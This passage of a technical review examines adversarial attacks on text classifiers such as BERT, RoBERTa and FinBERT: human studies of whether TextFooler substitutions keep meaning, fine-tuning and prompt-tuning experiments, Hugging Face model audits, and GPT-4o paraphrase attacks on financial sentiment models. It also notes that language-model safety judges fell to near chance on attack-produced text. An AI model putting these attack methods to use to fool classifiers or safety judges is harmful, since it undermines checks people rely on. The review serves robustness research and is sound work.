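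Raman and colleagues found a larger loss, in question answering rather than sentiment. They gave machine-learning graduate students 250 items from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. TextFooler had altered 167 of them to fool a RoBERTa model tuned through prompts and trained to resist attacks, and the other 83 were originals. The students answered 85% of the originals and 74% of the altered items correctly, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They recognised 29% of the altered texts as altered and wrongly suspected 6% of the originals.

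The 11-point drop in accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so its size is uncertain. It may also be a poor guide to reviews, because changing one word in a passage can change the fact needed to answer the question, whereas reviewers usually express their opinion more than once.

### Does the meaning survive?

Morris and colleagues asked a stricter question of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They took 100 successful TextFooler attacks from each of MR, IMDB and Yelp and collected ten ratings per attack. The workers saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". The averages were 3.37 on MR, 3.41 on IMDB and 3.05 on Yelp, all closer to 3 ("not sure") than to the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that the study had set.

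We can't tell from those averages how many individual texts failed, but there are counts for other criteria. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts. Workers judged 57% of the altered MR snippets and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered.

Morris and colleagues also argue that asking people whether two texts are "similar" leads to overly favorable ratings, because texts that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. The 0.91 in the 2019 study came from this question.

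Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. According to their abstract, between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning. They attacked classifiers for Yelp reviews and AG News with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 single substitutions on a seven-point scale, seeing each one in a fragment of about eleven words. Each substitution received ten ratings. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions averaged above 5, the rating for "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved.

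Nobody rated a whole altered text. Hauser and colleagues instead counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of substitutions that raters accept. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two words has a 6% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the attacks, this came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

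The formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent. If good substitutions cluster in certain texts, its estimate is too low. Suppose every attack changes three words, and half of the texts receive only good substitutions while the rest receive only bad ones. Half of the attacks are then valid, but the formula gives 12.5%. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks, partly because readers are probably less willing to accept several changes at once. Only ratings of whole texts could settle this. In any case, a text can keep its label even if a substitution changes its meaning, so the 96% to 99% doesn't measure the share of attacks in which the classifier was right.

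*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) helps explain the low ratings. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", the proper synonym is "commend", but PWWS could also choose "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News texts to fool BERT. They found that 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

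TextFooler's word vectors did no better by this standard. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word, on average only 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. The test is severe because it rejects any near-synonym that WordNet doesn't list. Software rather than people decided which sense each word had. The results are also little evidence of whether the sentiment labels still hold, because a phrase like "I highly urge it" is bad English but wouldn't be read as a complaint.

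Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers about both label and meaning, and their results for TextFooler help reconcile the other studies. Readers gave the correct label to 85.9% of its texts, but suspected 61.5% of being computer-altered and rated how well they preserved the original meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. TextFooler's altered reviews often read strangely and don't quite keep the original meaning, but readers can usually still tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

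### Stricter limits on the attack

One way to deal with bad substitutions is to forbid them and measure how often the attack still works. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler and used human ratings to set its limits. A replacement word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, and the altered passage had to score at least 0.98 on sentence similarity. They give TextFooler's own word threshold as 0.5, as do Hauser and colleagues, although the 2019 paper gives 0.7. They also added a grammar checker. Workers now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, with scores of 4.18 on MR, 4.06 on IMDB and 3.94 on Yelp.

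The attack success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on MR rose to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

Hauser and colleagues changed TextFooler to compare each altered text with the original instead of the previous version. With the thresholds unchanged, this lowered the attack's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 49.2%. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 and the sentence threshold to 0.9 lowered it further, to 11.1%.

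These results show that much of TextFooler's success depends on loose limits, but they don't show that every blocked attack was invalid. A threshold of 0.9 rules out many acceptable words. Hauser and colleagues criticize Morris and colleagues on this point, since their own raters had accepted some substitutions with lower similarity. The limits were also tuned to preserve meaning, but a substitution can change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. One blocked attack changes "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Few readers would see a change of opinion, but BERT switched from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive.

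Some altered texts meet even the strict limits and still cause errors. In a review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's label. In another, changing "clever bits" to "clever traits" switched BERT's label from negative to positive. The second switch is still an error, though it was easy to cause because BERT had been only 60.8% confident in the original label.

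Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) deliberately collected such failures in *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran many attacks on several language tasks and had five annotators label the results. They report that only about 10% of the generated examples got at least four votes for the original label. The discarded texts had not necessarily misled people, because the procedure also removed texts that failed to fool all three target models and word-level changes to more than 15% of a text.

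The finished benchmark has 1,420 sentiment examples, about half of them from word-level attacks. ELECTRA, another pretrained encoder, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary versions of the benchmark's tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial ones. The low score shows that there are many valid failures, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the benchmark selects texts that fool similar models.

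### Language models as judges

The main human studies of altered reviews date from 2019 to 2023, and newer work has begun to replace human raters with language models. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, tested attacks that use only a classifier's label, not its probabilities. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly. On reviews altered to fool BERT, GPT-4o's consistency rate was about 61% to 66% across five attacks.

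If GPT-4o were as reliable as a human reader, about a third of those texts would have lost their label. But Guo and colleagues also attack GPT-4o in the same paper, so when it disagrees with the original label, the review's sentiment may have changed, or the changes may have fooled GPT-4o as they fooled BERT. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of language-model judges, compared their verdicts with human labels on whether a model's output was harmful, and found that the judges' performance fell to near chance on material produced by attacks. Such judges may do better on sentiment, which is easier to judge, but someone would have to check them against people on the same altered reviews.

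### How much of the gap remains

For TextFooler, the human studies allow a rough estimate of v, the share of successful attacks that preserve the text's label. If we ignore the other successful attacks, the remaining gap is the original gap times v. The judgments collected by Jin and colleagues suggest v = 92%, and those collected by Mozes and colleagues suggest 93%. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers were 2.9 points less accurate on TextFooler's texts than on unaltered ones. Readers who can't tell the sentiment guess correctly half the time, so this drop would fit an attack that made the sentiment impossible to tell in about 6% of the texts, or v = 94%.

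The table applies the lowest of these figures to the 2019 results for BERT. The last row gives the 2019 clean accuracies multiplied by the success rates under Morris and colleagues' strict limits.

| BERT's robustness gap under TextFooler | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 74.5 points | 77.3 points | 90.4 points |
| Attacks that keep the label (92%) | 68.5 points | 71.1 points | 83.2 points |
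| Attacks within the strict limits | 9.1 points | 12.6 points | 5.1 points |

The middle row better shows whether BERT misclassifies reviews whose sentiment people can still recognise. Even if we used the survey's raw 85.9% and attributed every disagreement to the attack, the gap on MR would be 64 points. The bottom row is closer to what an attacker could achieve if every change had to preserve the meaning and pass a grammar check. Those constraints matter when an altered text has to get past a careful human reader, but a classifier should still recognise the sentiment of a badly written review.

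The estimate is less reliable for other attacks, and for BAE on short reviews most of the gap could disappear. It probably holds for TextFooler with a cap on the number of changes, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of altered words and whether readers gave the correct label. Raman and colleagues' RoBERTa lost 53.4 points on SST-2 when TextFooler could change only 10% of the words, and applying the estimate would still leave a gap of about 49 points.

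## Experiments that compare ways and stages of fine-tuning

A classifier's weakness to adversarial attacks could come from pretraining, from fine-tuning in general or from one particular way of fine-tuning. Attacking only the finished classifier doesn't separate these possibilities. To do that, an experimenter has to keep the model and the attack fixed and change only the training. Two studies do this in detail. One adds an earlier stage of fine-tuning, and the other replaces the classification head.

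### One stage of fine-tuning or two

Turbal and colleagues compared ten models on three bias-detection tasks: hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained one version of each model directly on the target task (one stage) and another after one pass over a larger dataset for one of the other two tasks (two stages). They then attacked both versions with TextFooler and A2T.

Six two-stage sequences and two attacks give 12 comparisons per model. The attack success rate was higher after two stages in all 12 comparisons for RoBERTa-base, 11 for BERT-base, 9 for BERT-large and 8 for RoBERTa-large. Across all ten models, it was higher in 88 of 120 comparisons.

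The table averages the two attacks and the two possible first stages. Each cell gives the one-stage result and then the two-stage result.

| Model | Target task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Gender bias | 76.8% → 77.8% | 43.6% → 55.8% | 43.3% → 34.4% |
| BERT-base | Political bias | 69.0% → 67.0% | 47.0% → 51.6% | 36.6% → 32.4% |
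| BERT-base | Hate speech | 77.5% → 78.7% | 49.0% → 51.5% | 39.5% → 38.2% |
| BERT-large | Gender bias | 74.3% → 78.7% | 48.5% → 51.3% | 38.3% → 38.3% |
| BERT-large | Political bias | 68.2% → 67.8% | 50.0% → 49.5% | 34.1% → 34.2% |
| BERT-large | Hate speech | 73.2% → 75.7% | 49.1% → 51.6% | 37.8% → 36.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | Gender bias | 80.7% → 79.1% | 46.5% → 55.7% | 43.2% → 35.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | Political bias | 68.0% → 67.7% | 34.8% → 44.5% | 44.3% → 37.6% |
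| RoBERTa-base | Hate speech | 79.5% → 81.7% | 43.1% → 46.9% | 45.2% → 43.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Gender bias | 80.7% → 81.7% | 50.3% → 46.3% | 40.1% → 43.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Political bias | 70.8% → 71.7% | 35.5% → 47.4% | 45.7% → 37.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | Hate speech | 82.5% → 82.7% | 36.0% → 40.3% | 52.8% → 49.4% |

At the rates in the first row, BERT classifies 768 of 1,000 texts correctly after one stage of fine-tuning, and the attack flips 335 of those, leaving 433 correct. After two stages, it classifies 778 correctly, but the attack flips 434, leaving 344. The second stage adds 10 correct answers on unaltered text and loses 89 under attack. If the attack's success rate had stayed at 43.6%, 439 would have remained correct, so the loss comes entirely from the higher success rate.

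Turbal and colleagues tabulate relative changes, which look larger than changes in points. Their figure for this row is a 28% increase in the success rate, but the rise is 12.2 points. Their best-known example, a 20.4% increase for GPT-2, is a rise of 8.1 points. (The paper's text attributes it to hate speech, but the table lists it under gender bias.)

The paper presents the results as a possible trade-off between performance and robustness. A trade-off fits 7 of the 12 rows above, where clean accuracy and the success rate both rose. In 3 others, the success rate rose although clean accuracy fell, so the extra stage made the classifier worse in both respects. RoBERTa-large on gender bias improved in both respects.

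In 12 of the 24 TextFooler comparisons for BERT and RoBERTa, clean accuracy changed by at most one point. Accuracy under attack fell in 10 of those 12. The largest drop was for BERT-base on gender bias after a first stage of fine-tuning on political bias. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.3% to 17.3%. Higher clean accuracy can't explain this drop, because clean accuracy also fell slightly, from 76.8% to 76.5%.

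The twelve comparisons for each model are not fully independent, because both two-stage versions for a given task share one baseline and both attacks target the same trained classifiers. A single unusually robust one-stage run would therefore skew four comparisons. Turbal and colleagues report one figure per training sequence, with no measure of spread over repeated runs. This omission matters most for the larger models, whose results vary widely. RoBERTa-large had the only clear improvement in the table, but also one of the largest increases in the attacks' success rate.

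Larger models were affected less on average within the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. For the three models with more than a billion parameters, the team used LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Two of them, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Google's Gemma 2B, became harder to attack on political bias after two stages of fine-tuning, but they also lost about two points of clean accuracy. The team didn't fine-tune any model both with and without LoRA, so the results can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

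Turbal and colleagues suggest that the first stage might make a model forget useful features from pretraining or learn shortcuts that fail on the next task, but they don't test either idea directly. In another experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested it on hate speech again at the end. Its clean accuracy on hate speech had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9%, but A2T's success rate had also fallen, from 30.6% to 21.6%, so forgetting a task doesn't necessarily raise the attack success rate on it. Accuracy under attack was almost unchanged, perhaps because the texts BERT began to misclassify were mainly borderline ones that A2T would have flipped anyway.

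None of these datasets measures sentiment, and clean accuracy was mostly between 67% and 83%, well below what BERT reaches on reviews. The study is good evidence that an extra fine-tuning stage on a related task often makes small models easier to attack, but weaker evidence about the usual single stage on reviews. A closer test could use pairs of sentiment models published on Hugging Face in which one is a further fine-tuned copy of the other.

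### Replacing the head with a prompt

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on all the labelled data, as usual, but had the models answer by filling in a blank, as in pretraining, instead of using an added classification head. They call this model-tuning via prompts.

For SST-2, the prompt might be "The statement is", followed by a blank, placed after the review. The model's pretrained output layer gives every word in its vocabulary a score for that blank. The method looks only at the scores for "positive" and "negative". It repeats this with three other templates, such as "This is a ___ statement", and averages the results:

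score of a label = average over four templates of the score for that label's word

The classifier predicts the label with the higher score. Training adjusts all the model's weights to favour the correct word. None of the classifier's weights start from random values.

The classification head it replaces is larger in RoBERTa than in BERT. Raman and colleagues describe RoBERTa's head as a 768 × 768 layer followed by a 768 × 2 layer for two labels, with about 591,000 randomly initialized weights in total. BERT's head has only the 768 × 2 layer, with 1,536 weights.

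The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2, averaged over three training runs. The attacks on whole words could change at most 10% of them.

| | Head | Prompts | Head, adversarial training | Prompts, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| TextFooler | 40.2% | 46.9% | 44.0% | 53.8% |
| TextBugger | 65.4% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 70.3% | 78.1% | 74.3% | 81.7% |
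| Misspellings | 45.2% | 50.5% | 49.3% | 54.9% |

Fine-tuning with prompts raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points over fine-tuning with a classification head, but it raised accuracy under TextFooler by 6.7 points. If TextFooler had succeeded as often against the prompted model as against the one with a head, the higher clean accuracy would have added only about 0.1 points, so the rest of the gain is effective robustness. With 1,000 test texts, the 6.7-point gain is about three standard errors even if we treat the two results as independent. Prompts also did better under the three other attacks.

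The results for BERT are similar. Clean accuracy was 91.9% with a classification head and 91.7% with prompts, while accuracy under TextFooler rose from 38.3% with the head to 44.6% with prompts. Averaged over the four attacks, prompts raised accuracy on SST-2 by about 6 points for both models. The paper's reported average gain of 8% also includes two datasets where prompts helped more.

Raman and colleagues applied four forms of adversarial training to a RoBERTa with a head. The best reached 44.0% accuracy under TextFooler, less than prompts achieved without adversarial training. They then combined prompts with a simple form of adversarial training. For each training text, it calculates how a small change to the word vectors would raise the model's loss, moves the vectors one step in that direction and trains on the result. It leaves the vectors of the prompt's words unchanged. This raised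 accuracy under TextFooler by 6.9 points with prompts but only 3.8 with a head, without noticeably reducing clean accuracy in either case.

Prompts reduced RoBERTa's robustness gap under TextFooler by only about an eighth, though, from 53.4 points with a classification head to 47.0. Combining prompts with adversarial training still left a gap of 40 points. The advantage of prompts could also shrink or disappear without the 10% cap on changed words.

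### Training-set size and effective robustness

Raman and colleagues also compared the methods at equal clean accuracy. They trained RoBERTa on random fractions of a dataset, from 0.05% to 10%, once with a classification head and once with prompts, and plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy as one curve per method. At any given clean accuracy, the vertical distance between the curves is the difference in effective robustness.

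The curves cover BoolQ (a dataset of yes-or-no questions) and AG News, but not SST-2. On both datasets, the prompt-tuned models were more robust than models with a head at the same clean accuracy. On AG News, a prompt-tuned model needed only 5% of the training data to become about as robust as a model with a head trained on all of it.

Prompt-tuned models also learned faster when data were scarce. With 200 BoolQ examples, a model with a classification head did no better than guessing, while the prompt-tuned model was learning the task. This is a good reason to compare the methods at equal clean accuracy, since comparing them at equal training size would mix differences in robustness with differences in learning speed.

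On AG News, accuracy under attack rose faster for prompts as clean accuracy improved. More examples of the same task therefore seem to have improved both measures. In the experiments by Turbal and colleagues, the extra examples came from a different task, and accuracy under attack usually fell. The task for which the extra examples are labeled may matter more than the number of examples.

Raman and colleagues ran a related test on sentiment classification, without adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model on 1,000 examples from each of five review datasets, then tested each model on all five. They also tried a third method, which trains the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model. Below, the five tests on a model's own dataset are averaged separately from the twenty on other datasets.

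| | Own dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Head trained first | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| Prompts | 91.6% | 89.2% |

On reviews from the same source as the training data, the methods scored within half a point of each other. On reviews from other sources, models fine-tuned with prompts scored 2.5 points higher than models with an ordinary classification head. The overlap between Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 doesn't explain this gap, because prompts also scored higher on other pairs of datasets. For example, models trained on IMDB scored 81.9% on Rotten Tomatoes with prompts and 78.1% with a classification head.

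### Is the random head to blame?

Raman and colleagues think the head weakens a model partly because its weights start at random. The idea comes from research on image models by Kumar and colleagues (2022). During training, an error in the output changes the head and also passes back into the pretrained layers. For a simple head with weight matrix W, the signal that reaches the pretrained model is

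Wᵀ(p − y)

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for the other. If W is random, this signal points in a more or less arbitrary direction. The early updates can then distort useful pretrained features before the head has learned what to do with them.

One remedy is to train the head first, with the pretrained model frozen. When full fine-tuning begins, the head already separates the classes fairly well, so the errors are smaller and the updates point in more useful directions. Another remedy is to use a smaller head. Raman and colleagues tried both with RoBERTa, but only on BoolQ and AG News. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under TextFooler.

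| Way of fine-tuning | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 80.6%, 28.2% | 94.5%, 42.8% |
| Head without the 768 × 768 layer | 81.3%, 37.4% | 93.7%, 46.7% |
| Small head, trained first | 81.6%, 37.5% | 94.5%, 46.5% |
| Final layer trained first, random 768 × 768 layer added | 81.3%, 33.9% | 94.5%, 44.2% |
| Answer words scored at the first token, without a blank | 82.4%, 36.5% | 94.7%, 47.2% |
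| Prompt, one template | 81.9%, 35.9% | 94.6%, 48.6% |
| Prompts, four templates | 82.0%, 42.9% | 94.3%, 51.4% |

Removing the large random layer raised accuracy under attack by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.9 on AG News. The paper reports an average gain of about 8%, which is much closer to the BoolQ result than to the AG News result. Training the small head first gave almost the same result as using a small head without training it first. Adding a random 768 × 768 layer to the version whose final layer had been trained first removed much of the gain. These results support the idea that the large random layer does some harm.

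BERT's results make it unlikely that this layer is the whole explanation. If it were, removing the head should help BERT less than RoBERTa, because BERT's head never had the large layer. But on SST-2, removing the head helped both models about equally. On AG News, prompts raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 8.8 points and RoBERTa's by 8.6. RoBERTa gained much more than BERT only on BoolQ.

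Raman and colleagues' other explanation is that filling in a blank matches the pretraining task. To test it, they repeated the comparison with a RoBERTa that had not been pretrained. Prompts no longer helped. On BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler was 11.7% with a prompt and 14.8% with a head, and on AG News it was 12.2% and 13.4%. The advantage of prompts therefore depends on pretraining, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If the random head reduced robustness by distorting pretrained features, prompts would also lose their advantage in an untrained model, which has no such features to distort.

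On BoolQ, accuracy under attack was 35.9% with one template and 37.4% with the small head. Four other single templates gave between 36.1% and 38.5%, including the meaningless "Ruby emerald" followed by a blank. Once the large random layer is removed, a single prompt therefore has no clear advantage on BoolQ. The remaining gain came from averaging four templates, which makes the attack harder because a substitution has to change the combined score. On AG News, a single template beat the small head by 1.9 points, and using four templates added another 2.8.

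Some of the apparent benefit of prompts therefore comes from combining several predictions. A fairer comparison would also average predictions from several models with heads, or across several versions of each input. Raman and colleagues don't report single-template results for SST-2, so we can't tell how much of the 6.7-point gain on reviews came from averaging. Averaging also makes each prediction about 50% slower than with a standard head.

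The choice of answer words hardly matters. On BoolQ, accuracy under attack was 42.1% when the answer words were "jack" and "john" and 42.9% when they were "true" and "false". With enough labelled data, RoBERTa can learn to use almost any word as a label, so the advantage of prompts probably doesn't come from what the model learned about the answer words' meanings in pretraining.

### What pretraining contributes

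The 2019 attack experiments did not separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. Comparing RoBERTa with and without pretraining does, because the architecture stays the same. With a standard head on AG News, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 94.5% and accuracy under TextFooler from 13.4% to 42.8%. The attack success rate fell from 85% to 55%.

Pretraining also made the final classifier more accurate and more robust on BoolQ, though the gains were smaller. Clean accuracy rose from 67.0% to 80.6% and accuracy under attack from 14.8% to 28.2%, while the attack success rate fell from 78% to 65%.

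This limits how much damage we can attribute to fine-tuning. A randomly initialized head may spoil some of what the model learned in pretraining, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa is still far more robust than the same network trained on the task from scratch. Raman and colleagues did not run this test on SST-2, so the results on reviews could differ.

### Does longer training make the classifier weaker?

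Attacking copies of a model saved at regular points during fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning gradually destroys robustness. A brief search found no curve of robustness over training for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT or RoBERTa on SST-2 or IMDB. The published curves for text mostly come from adversarial training, where robustness tends to improve.

Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with their own adversarial method and attacked it after each pass over the data. Accuracy under attack tended to rise slowly with more passes. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT for twelve passes with altered texts added to the data. Robustness to an attack that allowed loose synonyms was highest after the last pass, but two or three passes were enough against attacks with stricter synonym limits.

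*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports that its attack succeeded less and less often as adversarial training continued, while clean accuracy on IMDB gradually fell. But in all three experiments, each additional pass trained the model further on altered inputs, so we can't infer from them what additional passes over ordinary reviews would do. Adversarial training may also cause forgetting of its own, which the RIFT method in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) addresses.

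There is some indirect reason to suspect that long training hurts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, propose making BERT more resistant to attacks by restricting how far its training loss can fall. The method builds on a technique called flooding, which replaces the usual loss L with

|L − b| + b

for some small positive number b. While L is above b, training proceeds normally. Once L drops below b, the sign of the update reverses and pushes the loss back up. This stops the model from becoming ever more confident about training examples it already gets right. If flooding improves robustness, some of the weakness may develop late in fine-tuning, but only attacks on successive copies of a normally trained model could show when.

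Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues published such a curve for images in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025. They fine-tuned an image model in seven ways and attacked it as often as every 50 training steps. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy rose during both phases, reaching about 90%.

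A similar peak in text would be easy to miss, because most experimenters would first measure robustness after a full pass over the training data. With a batch size of 32, one pass over the 67,000 examples in the larger version of SST-2 takes about 2,100 steps. If robustness peaked at step 400, it could be falling well before that first measurement. It is uncertain whether text classifiers behave this way, because the image attack uses the model's gradients to change every pixel slightly, whereas TextFooler has to replace whole words.

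### Which layers change

Researchers can also study fine-tuning by comparing a model's internal vectors before and after, which doesn't require a working classifier at the start. Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) did this in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, a Google model that produces text. They gave the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each model the same sentences and averaged the token vectors at each layer to get one vector per sentence.

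They compared the results with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each version of the model, it first records how similar every sentence's vector is to every other's. It then checks how closely the two patterns of similarity agree. If K and L are the two tables of similarities, then

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how strongly two such tables are related after centring. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On most tasks, the scores fell gradually through the early layers and more sharply in the later ones. Fine-tuning therefore changes the last layers most.

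The large change in the last layers fits the random-head explanation, since the error signal reaches those layers first. But they would also change if fine-tuning were harmless, because they have to produce output the head can use, so a large change in a layer's vectors isn't evidence of lost robustness.

Neerudu and colleagues also measured the share of clean accuracy that the fine-tuned models kept after each of several kinds of edit to the text, without searching for the worst possible change. BERT kept 92% of its SST-2 accuracy when all the nouns were missing, 98% when words swapped places and 84% when about a tenth of the characters changed. By the same calculation, the BERT that Raman and colleagues attacked with TextFooler kept only 42%, although the attack could change at most a tenth of the words.

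BERT can thus tolerate a lot of random damage and still fail when an attacker chooses the words. Neerudu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models on these edits, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning made BERT better or worse at handling them.

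## Audits of published and commercial sentiment models

Developers upload fine-tuned classifiers to Hugging Face, and others download them, fine-tune them further and upload the results. An auditor can attack both versions without training anything. Such audits cover classifiers that people use, but the auditor cannot control how the two versions differ.

### Ten pairs on Hugging Face

In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the 45,688 text classifiers uploaded to a model-sharing site by January 2024 and traced which ones developers had built from which. Where the uploader had not entered the parent model's name, the team used ChatGPT to find it in the description. ChatGPT's answer was correct for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand. The 20 most downloaded models accounted for 86% of all downloads,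 and developers had built 137 other classifiers from a single DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2.

The team chose ten pairs in which both models had declared training data and at least 30 downloads. Three pairs start from FinBERT, a BERT model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral, so the ten pairs contain 18 distinct models. The team added two popular classifiers, for a total of 20.

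Each model faced six attacks on 100 texts from each of four datasets: SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon reviews. Three of the attacks were TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger. Of the other three, HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose which characters or words to change, SCPN rewrites a sentence's structure, and the third generates new texts with a separate neural network.

The attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, and between 30% and 78% of the time against individual models. TextFooler and PWWS had the highest success rates.

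In all eight pairs of BERT-type models, the further fine-tuned version was easier to attack, by an average of 16.8 points. Two of these increases were more than 30 and more than 35 points, so the other six averaged less than 12. In both ELECTRA pairs, the further fine-tuned version was harder to attack. The average rise across all ten pairs was 12.6 points, which implies an average fall of about 4.4 points for ELECTRA.

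### Why the rise may not be lost robustness

Judging by the models' names, developers built only one of the ten pairs for English reviews. Others handle Japanese or Chinese sentiment, financial news, or posts about suicide. The two largest increases came from pairs in which the second model performs a different task from the first. In one, a detector of hate speech in tweets became a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets, and in the other, FinBERT became a classifier for environmental, social and governance topics. A model trained on Spanish tweets may well misread even unaltered English film reviews.

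Qin and colleagues may have counted ordinary errors as successful attacks. They define the success rate as the share of altered texts that the model misclassifies, but they don't report clean accuracy or say that they left out texts the model already got wrong. If they kept those texts, and the attacks left them misclassified, the success rate is one minus accuracy under attack, which rises when clean accuracy falls. Suppose the first model has 90% clean accuracy on reviews and the second, retrained for another task, has 70%. If an attack flips 45% of each model's correct answers, the success rate is 50.5% for the first and 61.5% for the second, an 11-point difference that comes entirely from clean accuracy.

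For some models, it is unclear what a correct answer would be. The reviews are labelled positive or negative, but a topic classifier outputs neither, and the paper doesn't explain how the team matched its labels to the reviews' labels. The texts also came from the datasets' training sets, so a sentiment model may have been trained on some of them, while a model for another task would not have.

Eight increases in eight pairs are unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each pair were equally likely to go up or down, all eight would go up once in 256 times. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, and the three that share FinBERT are not. Two decreases in two pairs would happen one time in four, so the evidence for a contrast with ELECTRA is weak.

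Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA benefits from its pretraining, in which the model learns to detect words that another network has replaced. This could make ELECTRA models more robust in general, but both models in a pair share this pretraining, so it doesn't readily explain why the second would be more robust than the first.

The paper also measures how often a text that fools the first model in a pair also fools the second. The introduction gives 71.3% and the results section gives 78.57%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Attacks on the second models succeeded 58.24% of the time when the texts weren't first selected for fooling the first model. Some of the extra success must come from reviews that are easy to attack on any model, such as lukewarm ones. Repeating the test on unrelated models would show how much comes from weaknesses the copy inherits from its parent.

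The result is in the same direction as in the controlled experiments by Turbal and colleagues, where an extra round of fine-tuning on a related task usually made small models easier to attack. The audit gives little evidence about the size of the effect on reviews. The one pair built for English reviews did become easier to attack, but one pair isn't enough to separate the effect of further training from that of the new data.

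### Paraphrases that fool FinBERT

Audits of FinBERT avoid the mismatch between model and test because they use the financial sentences it was built for. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) used paraphrases written by GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published the study in 2026. The accuracy figures below come from tommijohnsen's review of the journal version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

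For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases. The attack then scores each one:

score = similarity to the original according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity to the original according to the target model

A high score means GPT-4o represents the two sentences as nearly the same while the target represents them as different. GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attack tests at most the three best candidates on the target. Leippold and Can Turetken call this a white-box attack, presumably because it needs the target's internal vectors. The review calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. The distinction hardly matters for FinBERT, since anyone can download the model. According to Can Türetken's master's thesis on the same method, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), the attacker doesn't need human sentiment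 labels. The attack could therefore work on fresh news.

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Financial PhraseBank, original sentences | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on Financial PhraseBank, paraphrases | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels changed, Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels changed, financial tweets | 54% | low forties |
| Labels changed, SEntFiN headlines | 50% | low forties |

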